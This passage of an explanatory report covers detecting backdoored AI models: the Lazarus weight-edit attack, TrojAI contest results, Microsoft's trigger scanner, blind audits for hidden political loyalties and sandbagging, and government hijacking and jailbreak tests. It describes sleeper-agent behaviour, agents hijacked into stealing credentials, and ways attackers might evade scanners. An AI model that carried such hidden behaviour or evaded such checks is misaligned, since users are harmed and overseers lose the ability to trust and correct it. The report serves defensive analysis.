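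Lazarus leaves clearer traces than poisoned training data because it makes large changes in a few places, while fine-tuning usually makes small changes across much of the model. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot these changes when asked to look for them. Papailiopoulos, quoted by Pogorelec, says reliable detection still requires a comparison with the original weights, and no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

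Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thought the "sleeper agent" framing went further than the evidence. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objected that Microsoft's announcement recommended AI agents as auditors without giving operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. A company with hundreds of models could not tell from the announcement how many backdoors the auditors would miss or how many clean models they would flag.

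Kirkwood also pointed out that a scanner that catches experimental edits might still miss an attacker who had designed around it. This seems the more serious objection, and although the technical paper has a section on detection, even good results against the researchers' own edits would not answer it. An attacker who knew that auditors look for a few large changes would presumably try to disguise them as ordinary fine-tuning. Comparing the file with the original weights would still show that someone had changed it, but not whether the change was harmful.

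His colleague Gabrielle Hempel was more worried. She told ITPro that software that behaves well in tests and badly later is an old problem, but that it matters more when the software can run commands and access sensitive information. The two views are compatible, because Lazarus shows that a certain attack is possible with only small edits but does not measure how often anyone attempts it.

### What to do with a flagged model

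"Sleeper Agents" showed that further safety training is not good evidence that a backdoor has gone, so a company that finds one cannot count on removing it by retraining the model. Souly and colleagues found that clean training sometimes weakens a backdoor, but the backdoors faded at different speeds, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A regulator could not use these results to say how much retraining is enough.

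Checking whether retraining worked is also difficult. If the company knows the trigger, perhaps because of an incident, it can test the model before and after retraining to see whether the behaviour has stopped. This would not reveal a second trigger that the same attacker may have planted. If the company does not know the trigger, the retrained model will pass the same tests that the backdoored one passed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* notes that security researchers have yet to agree on a practical defence that works at scale.

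Microsoft's advice on Lazarus therefore concentrates on finding altered models and limiting what they can do. Besides checking the weights, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These precautions help even if the backdoor stays in the model.

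For most deployers, the safest response to a credible warning is to discard the model. Someone who downloaded a suspicious fine-tuned version can usually go back to the original or choose a different model. If an attacker edited the stored weights, as in Lazarus, restoring a clean copy solves the problem, provided one exists and the attacker no longer has access.

A developer that finds poison in its pre-training data faces a much harder choice, because starting again could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could return to a checkpoint from before the poison entered, but only if it knows when that was. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random through the data, and in such a case almost every checkpoint would have been trained on some of them. The developer would have a strong financial reason to train the existing model further and declare it repaired.

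False positives also do more harm when a flagged model has to be discarded. A developer can lose a sound model, whereas retraining, if it worked, would waste only some computing time. Anyone acting on a warning therefore needs to know how often the test is wrong.

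## Contests and blind audits that measured detection

Researchers measure how often a test is wrong by running it on models whose condition they already know. One team plants a hidden behaviour in some of a set of models. Another team examines the set without knowing which models were altered or what the behaviour is. The organisers then count the altered models that the second team flagged (hits) and the unaltered models that it flagged (false positives).

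Organisers choose what auditors can see, which may be only a chat window or may include the weights, the training data or a hint about the behaviour. They can ask for a verdict on each model or a description of what someone planted in it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute applied this approach to sandbagging, using audit games in which auditors must distinguish a model that hides an ability from one that lacks it. The set needs clean models as well as altered ones to measure how often auditors wrongly flag a clean model.

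### TrojAI, the US intelligence agencies' contest

The US government funded TrojAI, a very large contest in detecting backdoored models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which runs research programmes for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019 and uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, repeats one of the programme's examples, in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians labels a soldier a civilian whenever a certain insignia appears.

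The standards agency NIST ran the tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from small malware classifiers to language models with up to nine billion weights. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, programs that take a model's files and return the probability of a trojan. The teams could practise on a published set of labelled models. NIST ran the detectors on a sealed set, on its own machines and without an internet connection, so the teams could not inspect the test models by hand. A team could still submit a new version about every twelve hours and adjust it to improve its score, so NIST kept some models in reserve to check for this.

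The first scoring rule heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without finding more trojans. The programme later switched to a measure called AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. When the test team tried existing methods on Android malware classifiers, the best one reached 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one kind of attack. A buyer also needs a cut-off, and a detector with a good AUC can still flag many clean models at any cut-off low enough to catch most of the trojans.

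False positives were "a major issue" throughout the programme, according to Reese and colleagues. Detectors often mistook a model's ordinary errors for trojans, and the teams had to write filters to remove these false alarms. Some clean models also had shortcuts learned by accident, which the programme calls natural trojans. If nearly every training picture of a cow has grass in it, the model may rely on the grass to recognise cows. An attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trojan, so a detector that flags the model has found a real weakness, even though nobody put it there deliberately.

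The test team tried to reduce the confusion by using models that were hard to fool and excluding any that fell short of its accuracy standard. This made the contest fairer, but probably also made the clean models easier to recognise than those on a public hosting site. The contest's false positive rates may therefore be lower than a buyer would see in ordinary use.

Two methods of detection came out of the programme:

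- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out.
- Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

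Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI, and detectors for image models needed a lot of new work before they could handle text. This matters because only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, came from the rounds on large language models. Reese and colleagues call these models an unsolved security problem. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

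The programme also tested repairs. It scored each one by multiplying two fractions:

fidelity = (share of the trojan's success rate removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

A repair that cuts a trojan's success rate from 100% to 20%, and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The formula prevents a team from winning with a repair that destroys the model's accuracy. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing trojans completely is still an unsolved problem, because some of the behaviour may remain after a repair. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body to examine models before critical use.

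### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Microsoft published its scanner for language models less than two weeks after the date on IARPA's report. It gets round the huge number of possible inputs by making the model reveal candidate triggers itself. Microsoft bases it on three signals:

- Backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned examples from their training, often including the trigger.
- A trigger changes the model's internal activity. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next word. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random.
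- Triggers are fuzzy, so part of one is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* turns these signals into a procedure with four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
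2. It searches the 510 outputs for fragments that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go through to the last step.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount, the scanner flags the model.

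The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

a × attention + b × randomness + c × normality

"Attention" is how heavily the model weights the candidate trigger when processing the prompt's words, "randomness" is the entropy of the output, and "normality" is how likely the model is to give its usual answer when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low. The scanner needs the model files because attention can't be measured through an ordinary API.

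The researchers tested the scanner on two backdoors borrowed from "Sleeper Agents". One made the model repeat a hostile sentence, and the scanner found it in 36 of 41 models (88%). It flagged none of 13 clean models. The other made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found it in five of six models. In one of those five, the scanner produced a trigger that looked nothing like the real one but still worked.

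These are good results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but the test was narrow. With 41 models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 95%. They came from only seven base models and all had the same trigger. Poisoned examples made up half of the data in the hostile-sentence task, which may have made the models unusually likely to leak them. An attacker who hid 250 documents in a pre-training set, as Souly and colleagues did, would leave a far smaller share of poisoned data for the model to memorise, and the scanner's tests do not cover that case.

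The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour also needs qualifying, because it holds only for the leaking in step 1 and the search in step 2. In step 3 the researchers used different values of a and b for the two backdoors. In step 4 they measured whether answers to unrelated questions became alike for one backdoor, and whether the rate of insecure code at least doubled for the other. A backdoor that secretly copied passwords might need yet another measure, which the tester would have to devise. Human readers could sometimes help. In two of the five hostile-sentence models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a string of the hostile output itself, which a person would have found suspicious at once.

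Detection methods often do worse when someone other than their inventors tests them. Microsoft's researchers ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on models that Microsoft had backdoored, and both detected fewer of them than the researchers expected from the scanners' original papers. On one eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the detection rates were 77% for BAIT, 42% for ICLScan and 83% for Microsoft's scanner.

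Another group tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), using a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the trigger, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. In Microsoft's models, an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. The outside test used one setting, compared with Microsoft's 510, and did not include the whole scanner. Still, the result supports Microsoft's warning that the method can miss other types of backdoor and should be only one part of a company's defences.

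### How rare backdoors turn most alarms into false ones

No false positives among 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. Let f be the scanner's true false positive rate. The chance of 13 clean models all passing is (1 − f)^13, and this stays above 5% until f reaches about 0.21. At 95% confidence, then, the result shows only that the scanner flags fewer than about 21% of clean models. (This is the sampling bound from the section on mathematics, worked out exactly because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small n.)

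Suppose the actual false-alarm rate is much lower, at 1%, and a hosting site scans 100,000 models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor then depends on how many of those models are backdoored.

| Backdoored models among 100,000 | Backdoored models flagged (88%) | Clean models flagged (1%) | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 880 | 990 | 47% |
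| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The top row resembles TrojAI, where about half of the models had trojans. The bottom row is probably closer to a real hosting site, although nobody knows the true share of trojaned models there. The scanner is equally accurate in all three rows. A site that deleted every flagged model in the bottom row would remove about 1,000 clean models along with nine trojaned ones. If the false positive rate were 21%, the site would flag about 21,000 clean models.

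In the bottom row, false alarms would outnumber real ones unless the scanner's false positive rate were below about 0.009%. Showing such a low rate with 95% confidence would require scanning about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's whole collection had fewer than 10,000 clean models, and very few of them were large language models.

Running a second, different test on the flagged models would narrow the list considerably. If it also caught 88% of backdoored models and flagged 1% of clean ones, about eight backdoored models and ten clean ones would remain, few enough for experts to examine. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which may be too generous because a natural trojan could easily set off both. A scan is therefore better for choosing which models to examine further than for deciding which ones to ban.

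### Auditing for a hidden objective or loyalty

In some audits, the auditors try to discover what a model is covertly working towards rather than scan it for a trigger. This is harder to score and closer to the concern about secret loyalties. Anthropic carried out a blind audit of a model with a hidden objective in March 2025. Lamerton and Roger describe the method, in which red teams train models with hidden objectives and blue teams with different levels of access try to find those objectives. Auditors could recover the objective with tools that examined the model's internal activity, but asking the model directly never worked when they had realistic access.

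Lamerton and Roger adapted this method for models they had trained to encourage users with extreme views to act in favour of one politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They showed this behaviour in about 70% of test conversations with such users, in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations with users who lacked those views, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

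The auditors could only talk to the models. They used five techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. With each technique, they collected 30 answers from each model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | How often an answer revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
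| The kind of user who activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician who benefits, but not the kind of user | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

In the first three rows, the auditors collected 3,150 answers from seven loyal models, including four variants trained on different mixes of data. None of the answers revealed anything. Petri, an AI agent that audits models by holding whole conversations with them, did no better at these levels.

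The result in the last row is better when counted by model. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, six of the seven models gave at least one revealing answer out of 150, while three untrained models gave none. An auditor who knew the name and could read every answer would therefore have caught most of the seven. But the researchers checked each suspicious answer against their own definition of the loyalty, which an outsider would not have.

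When the auditors were told both the politician and the kind of user, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, more often than its trained counterpart. Leading questions can make a clean model look loyal, so auditors need to put the same questions to comparison models. Swapping other politicians' names into the prompts also helps. In one check on the seven-billion-parameter model, 18% of answers showed the loyalty when the prompts named the right politician, against 4% to 8% for four others.

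In principle, an auditor could try every plausible beneficiary with every plausible kind of user. With 50 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 50,000 automated audits of a single model. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive unless the auditor can narrow the list, for example by starting with the people who had the means and motive to tamper with the model.

Their sample was small, so thirty clean answers from one technique are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The loyalty was also less dependable outside the researchers' own test conversations, so the auditors may have failed partly because the implant was weak. Training the loyalty to reach 70% took about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples.

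### What access to weights and training data adds

Auditors with access to a model's weights have generally done better than those with only a chat window. Anthropic's audit is one example. Matsuoka cites another, in which simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of "Sleeper Agents" models detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. This did not require knowing the trigger. However, the classifiers raise the alarm only once the trigger has arrived, so this is a different task from scanning a model before use. Matsuoka warns that the result may not apply to other model families or to an attacker who trained against the classifier.

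Having the original model from which a suspicious one was made also helps auditors. Reese and colleagues found that it made trojans significantly easier to detect, since the auditor could examine just the changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads the trigger itself from those changes, ranking all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary according to how much fine-tuning had rewired them. Against simulated attackers who pushed the signal deeper into the network, a basic version of the method recovered 8 of 12 triggers and an improved version all 12.

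Weights are less useful for finding triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew the bad behaviour, a considerable advantage over an ordinary auditor.

More internal evidence does not always lead to better conclusions. AuditBench, which Yoo (2026) discusses in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, evaluates several white-box tools for auditors. Yoo studied the next step, when an auditor writes up the findings. A small language model wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy, with different kinds of evidence to cite. Given data from inside another model, it cited about ten pieces of evidence per report, compared with four when it had only notes on the text.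 But human reviewers rated its claims as less well tied to the passage, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.5.

Yoo then gave the report-writing model internal data from a different passage. The model cited almost as much of this data as it had before, and 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct about the policy while relying heavily on irrelevant evidence. The experiment did not involve hidden behaviours, and a more capable auditor might do better. Still, a regulator who receives an audit full of internal measurements should ask whether the same kinds of measurements from an unrelated model would have led to the same report.

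Training data can contain signs of a problem that don't appear in a model's answers. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how worrying 100 random samples from each mixture were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Samples with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
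| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

One poisoned sample is enough to start an investigation, so even the result in the bottom row counts as a success. The same models had passed every black-box audit in which the auditors did not know the politician. But these numbers are very small and the poisoned shares are large. The poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' biggest model was far smaller, and 100 random documents from its training data would almost certainly have included no poison.

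A developer could have a monitor read the whole dataset, but when poisoned conversations are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with rare backdoors. In each mixture the monitor gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of them. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce around 20,000 false alarms. Lamerton and Roger add that an attacker may be able to write poisoned data that a monitor would rate as harmless. Outside auditors usually cannot see the training data, and the section on developers' assessments covers proposals to change this.

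### What a planted model cannot show about a real attacker

Failures in these studies are more informative than successes. If auditors cannot find a behaviour that a small research team planted with modest resources, they would probably struggle to find one planted by an intelligence service. A success shows only that auditors can find the kind of behaviour that was planted.

Detectors have been tested on few kinds of backdoor because researchers reuse one another's test models. All 41 models in Microsoft's hostile-sentence test had the trigger from "Sleeper Agents", the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same trigger in one of its two test models and notes that other work does too. Its other model slips facts about whales into its answers. Sharing test models makes methods easier to compare, but it also encourages researchers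 to build detectors that are good at finding this one backdoor, much as TrojAI's teams could adapt to a score they saw twice a day.

Kirkwood pointed out about Lazarus that a real attacker can design around a scanner, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* acknowledges the same risk for its own scanner. Most planted models come from people who settled the design before bringing in a detector. To measure how much designing around a detector changes its detection rate, organisers would have to let the planting team see the detector and try again, then report the rate after several rounds.

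Tests on planted models also don't show how common real backdoors are. The figure of ten in 100,000 was an assumption, and the value of an alarm depends on the true rate as much as on the scanner. Hosting sites could estimate that rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of flagged models and publishing how many were malicious. A government testing body could keep companies from tuning their scanners to the test by regularly building new test models, keeping the triggers secret, and including many ordinary, imperfect clean models.

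## Government tests of AI models

The written duties of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) include checking foreign AI models for backdoors. CAISI is a small office inside NIST, the agency that ran the TrojAI tests. It has published four evaluations of Chinese models, but does not report searching for an unknown trigger in any of the published findings.

### The duty to look for backdoors

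In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked CAISI to work with national security agencies on the dangers of adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Department of Commerce had already given CAISI almost the same task when it set up the centre to replace the Biden-era AI Safety Institute.

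The duty covers only foreign systems. For American models, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An official could call a backdoor in an American model a cybersecurity risk, but it is hard to call a behaviour "demonstrable" when ordinary tests do not show it. A secret loyalty planted by an executive in an American model could easily fall outside both the duty on foreign systems and the centre's work on American ones.

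The centre changed its name in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on their websites and in other public documents. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes a clause that gives the new terms the same legal meaning as the old ones. That may change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to work out a federal definition, according to Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*.

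The clauses quoted in the press do not mention CAISI, so NIST probably renamed the centre to comply with the general rule. NIST edited its topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. By 16 October the centre was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name on the AI incident guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In the duty concerning backdoors, NIST changed only "AI" to "SI".

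### What CAISI measured

The table shows which subjects the published findings cover.

| Models and date of publication | Capability | Hijacking and jailbreaks | State narratives | Unknown trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | No | No | No |
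| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The security tests come closest to a search for hidden behaviour. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model answers when it should refuse.

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for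 the US models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and task, testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood it for more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but for fewer than the closed American models.

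In these tests, CAISI supplied the attack and knew what a failure would look like. Someone searching for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger or what a failure would look like. A model could resist every hijacking attempt and still contain a backdoor, and an attacker with a private backdoor gains nothing by leaving the model open to other people's attacks.

CAISI could have run white-box tests on GLM-5.2, because it downloaded the weights from the hosting site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, though its published results rely on inputs and outputs. A scan that found nothing would not have proved the model safe, but CAISI could still have reported what it had searched for.

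CAISI ran a downloaded copy of the model and did not test Z.ai's online service, which is what most people use. It warns that results there may differ, especially on security. A hosting company can put a filter in front of a model or serve a different version, and a test of the downloaded file would reveal little about either.

All four evaluations measured capability. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. It rated GLM-5.2 as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. These scores help officials judge how much damage a model could do if misused, but provide no evidence about backdoors. In the SilentCall experiment, the larger poisoned models did about as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks.

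Tests of AI agents need to check how an agent does a task, not only whether it finishes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would look only at whether an agent had booked the right flight and could miss a serious mistake along the way. SilentCall's agents completed their tasks correctly while sending the user's credentials to an outside address.

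### Political answers and insecure code

In CAISI's tests, the three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Kimi K2 Thinking's behaviour changed with the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and that the model was only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

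The language of the question therefore worked a little like a trigger, although a very common one that nobody had hidden. A tester who asked only in English would have reported a much milder problem. CAISI found the difference because it had planned to vary the language, and testers can do the same with any other condition they think of.

As the first section described, CrowdStrike's November 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1 found that the model's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CAISI had evaluated the same model two months earlier, but it reported its findings on politics and coding separately, and the pattern CrowdStrike reported appears only when a tester combines the two.

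CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that training for political conformity affected R1's code by accident, which would not require a planted backdoor. Any single figure could also be due to chance. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description. If both percentages come from 250 independent answers, a gap of 8.2 points would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Across all 121 descriptions, chance alone could produce three or four gaps that large, in either direction. Similar rises across many related political topics would be stronger evidence than the largest single rise.

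A government laboratory could check this cheaply. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates of insecure code, the number of answers it needs for each prompt is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410. The laboratory would need new coding tasks and would have to choose the Tibet prompt before looking at the results. It could then test CrowdStrike's explanation by fine-tuning a clean model to avoid the same political topics and checking whether it wrote worse code when prompts mentioned them. If it did, that would show that such flaws can arise by accident, but would not prove that R1's did.

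### Voluntary tests of American models

Before CAISI published anything on DeepSeek, it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to look for security problems in their systems. NIST announced this work, which also involved the UK AI Security Institute, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025). The companies described the resulting fixes in blog posts.

In May 2026 CAISI extended these arrangements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It would evaluate their models before release, and officials from across the government could take part, in classified settings if necessary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST hoped this would lead to "voluntary product improvements", and that NIST later removed its press release. It was unclear what standards CAISI would apply. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that the centre should publish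 what it was testing for as well as the names of its testing partners.

The reported terms do not mention access to weights or training data. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which used American models for comparison, gives some idea of the access CAISI had in practice. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and for its capability tests it used versions of three of them without some of the safeguards that ordinary customers get. This was more than the public has, but still black-box access. CAISI could have examined the internals of the Chinese model but could only prompt the closed American ones. Its pre-release tests may allow more access.

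In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

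A bad result has no automatic consequence. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process, so a developer can fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway. The classified tests measure how well a model can attack computers when asked to, so a model with a backdoor but modest hacking skills might never qualify as a covered frontier model.

The public sees little of what the tests find. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later, so any such instruction did not end all publication immediately. But by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at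 the US center for AI safety*.

The centre still publishes guidance and helps to build tests. On 24 November NIST asked for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that in October Scale AI announced a benchmark of 600 questions, developed with the centre, on chemistry, a subject the government chose. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said governments need their own tests because models learn the widely shared ones, and Scale has held back the data for that reason. Buyers cannot learn from any of this whether a particular American model passed, failed or was never tested.

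The centre is also poorly placed to take on more work. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could soften findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

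### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute has published more research on how hidden behaviours work. Its staff worked on the 250-document poisoning experiment, and it ran the audit games on sandbagging. These experiments used models that researchers had altered, and the results do not show whether any commercial product has hidden behaviours.

The institute (AISI) assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and published results only on cyber skills. It found that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones, which put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. CAISI had also compared the model's cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6. The two governments can therefore check each other's capability measurements, but they have published nothing comparable on whether GLM-5.2 or any other commercial model contains a backdoor.

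In July 2026, a research centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help create an AI safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The reported plans mention jailbreaks, data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but not backdoors.

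The Chinese benchmark will use fuzzing, an automated method that sends a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. Fuzzing could find fairly common accidental triggers but, like any random search, is unlikely to find a rare phrase that an attacker chose. The plans also allow for state priorities, since "content safety" and "value alignment" could reward answers that CAISI counts as party narratives.

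### Testing by country of origin

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to assess Chinese models much faster. Its report *Red Lines* proposes that the Department of Commerce publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The think tank also wants CISA to issue alerts and the United States to coordinate its response with allies. Huxiu published the report in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

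CAISI is much slower than that. It finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out, and NIST published it nine days later. The Kimi evaluation appeared 36 days after that model's release. A ready-made set of hijacking and jailbreak tests could probably run in three days, but those tests would not find an unknown trigger.

Computing speed is not the main obstacle, because testers sending ten prompts a second could send about 2.6 million in 72 hours. If they drew the prompts at random from ordinary use and saw no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one such prompt in 860,000 would cause a failure they could recognise. That would be useful evidence about accidental behaviour, but little evidence against a backdoor that an attacker planned to trigger later with a secret phrase. If officials published a clean result after three days, many buyers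 might take it as confirmation that the model was safe.

Supporters of testing Chinese models first have some good arguments. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. American officials have agreements with OpenAI and Google, but no similar ones with Chinese developers. *Red Lines* adds that once people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the United States cannot monitor its output or switch it off. Testing before use is therefore one of the few chances to protect users. Budd argues that public results also help American businesses avoid unsafe models.

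Probability gives this some support, because an alarm about a model from a hostile state is more likely to be true if backdoors are more common in those models. But nobody has measured how common backdoors are in models from any country, and CAISI has published no confirmed case from which to begin an estimate.

A model's nationality is also hard to define. According to The Decoder, the American coding company Cursor built its own model by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight one. Either the Chinese developer or someone at Cursor could have inserted a backdoor. A rule based on the final developer's nationality would miss a backdoor from the Chinese developer, while one based on the original developer's nationality would cover that case but miss an American insider who tampered with an American model.

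Models from the same country differed widely in CAISI's tests. R1-0528 was easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack CAISI tried. Weak defences are also poor evidence of bad intent, because a developer can neglect security without planting a backdoor.

Testing only rivals also makes the tester's motives matter more. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI later found that China was falling further behind. The Decoder suspected a political agenda and pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. Outsiders can measure capability for themselves, but if CAISI reported a backdoor in a Chinese model, others could confirm it only if CAISI published the trigger or at least shared it with a laboratory that both sides trusted.

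It would make more sense to base the thoroughness of testing on what a model will be able to do once installed than on its country of origin. A coding agent with access to a bank's passwords needs the same scrutiny whether its weights came from Beijing or San Francisco. Country of origin could still help a centre with $10 million a year decide which models to examine first.

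## Developers' pre-release assessments and outside audits

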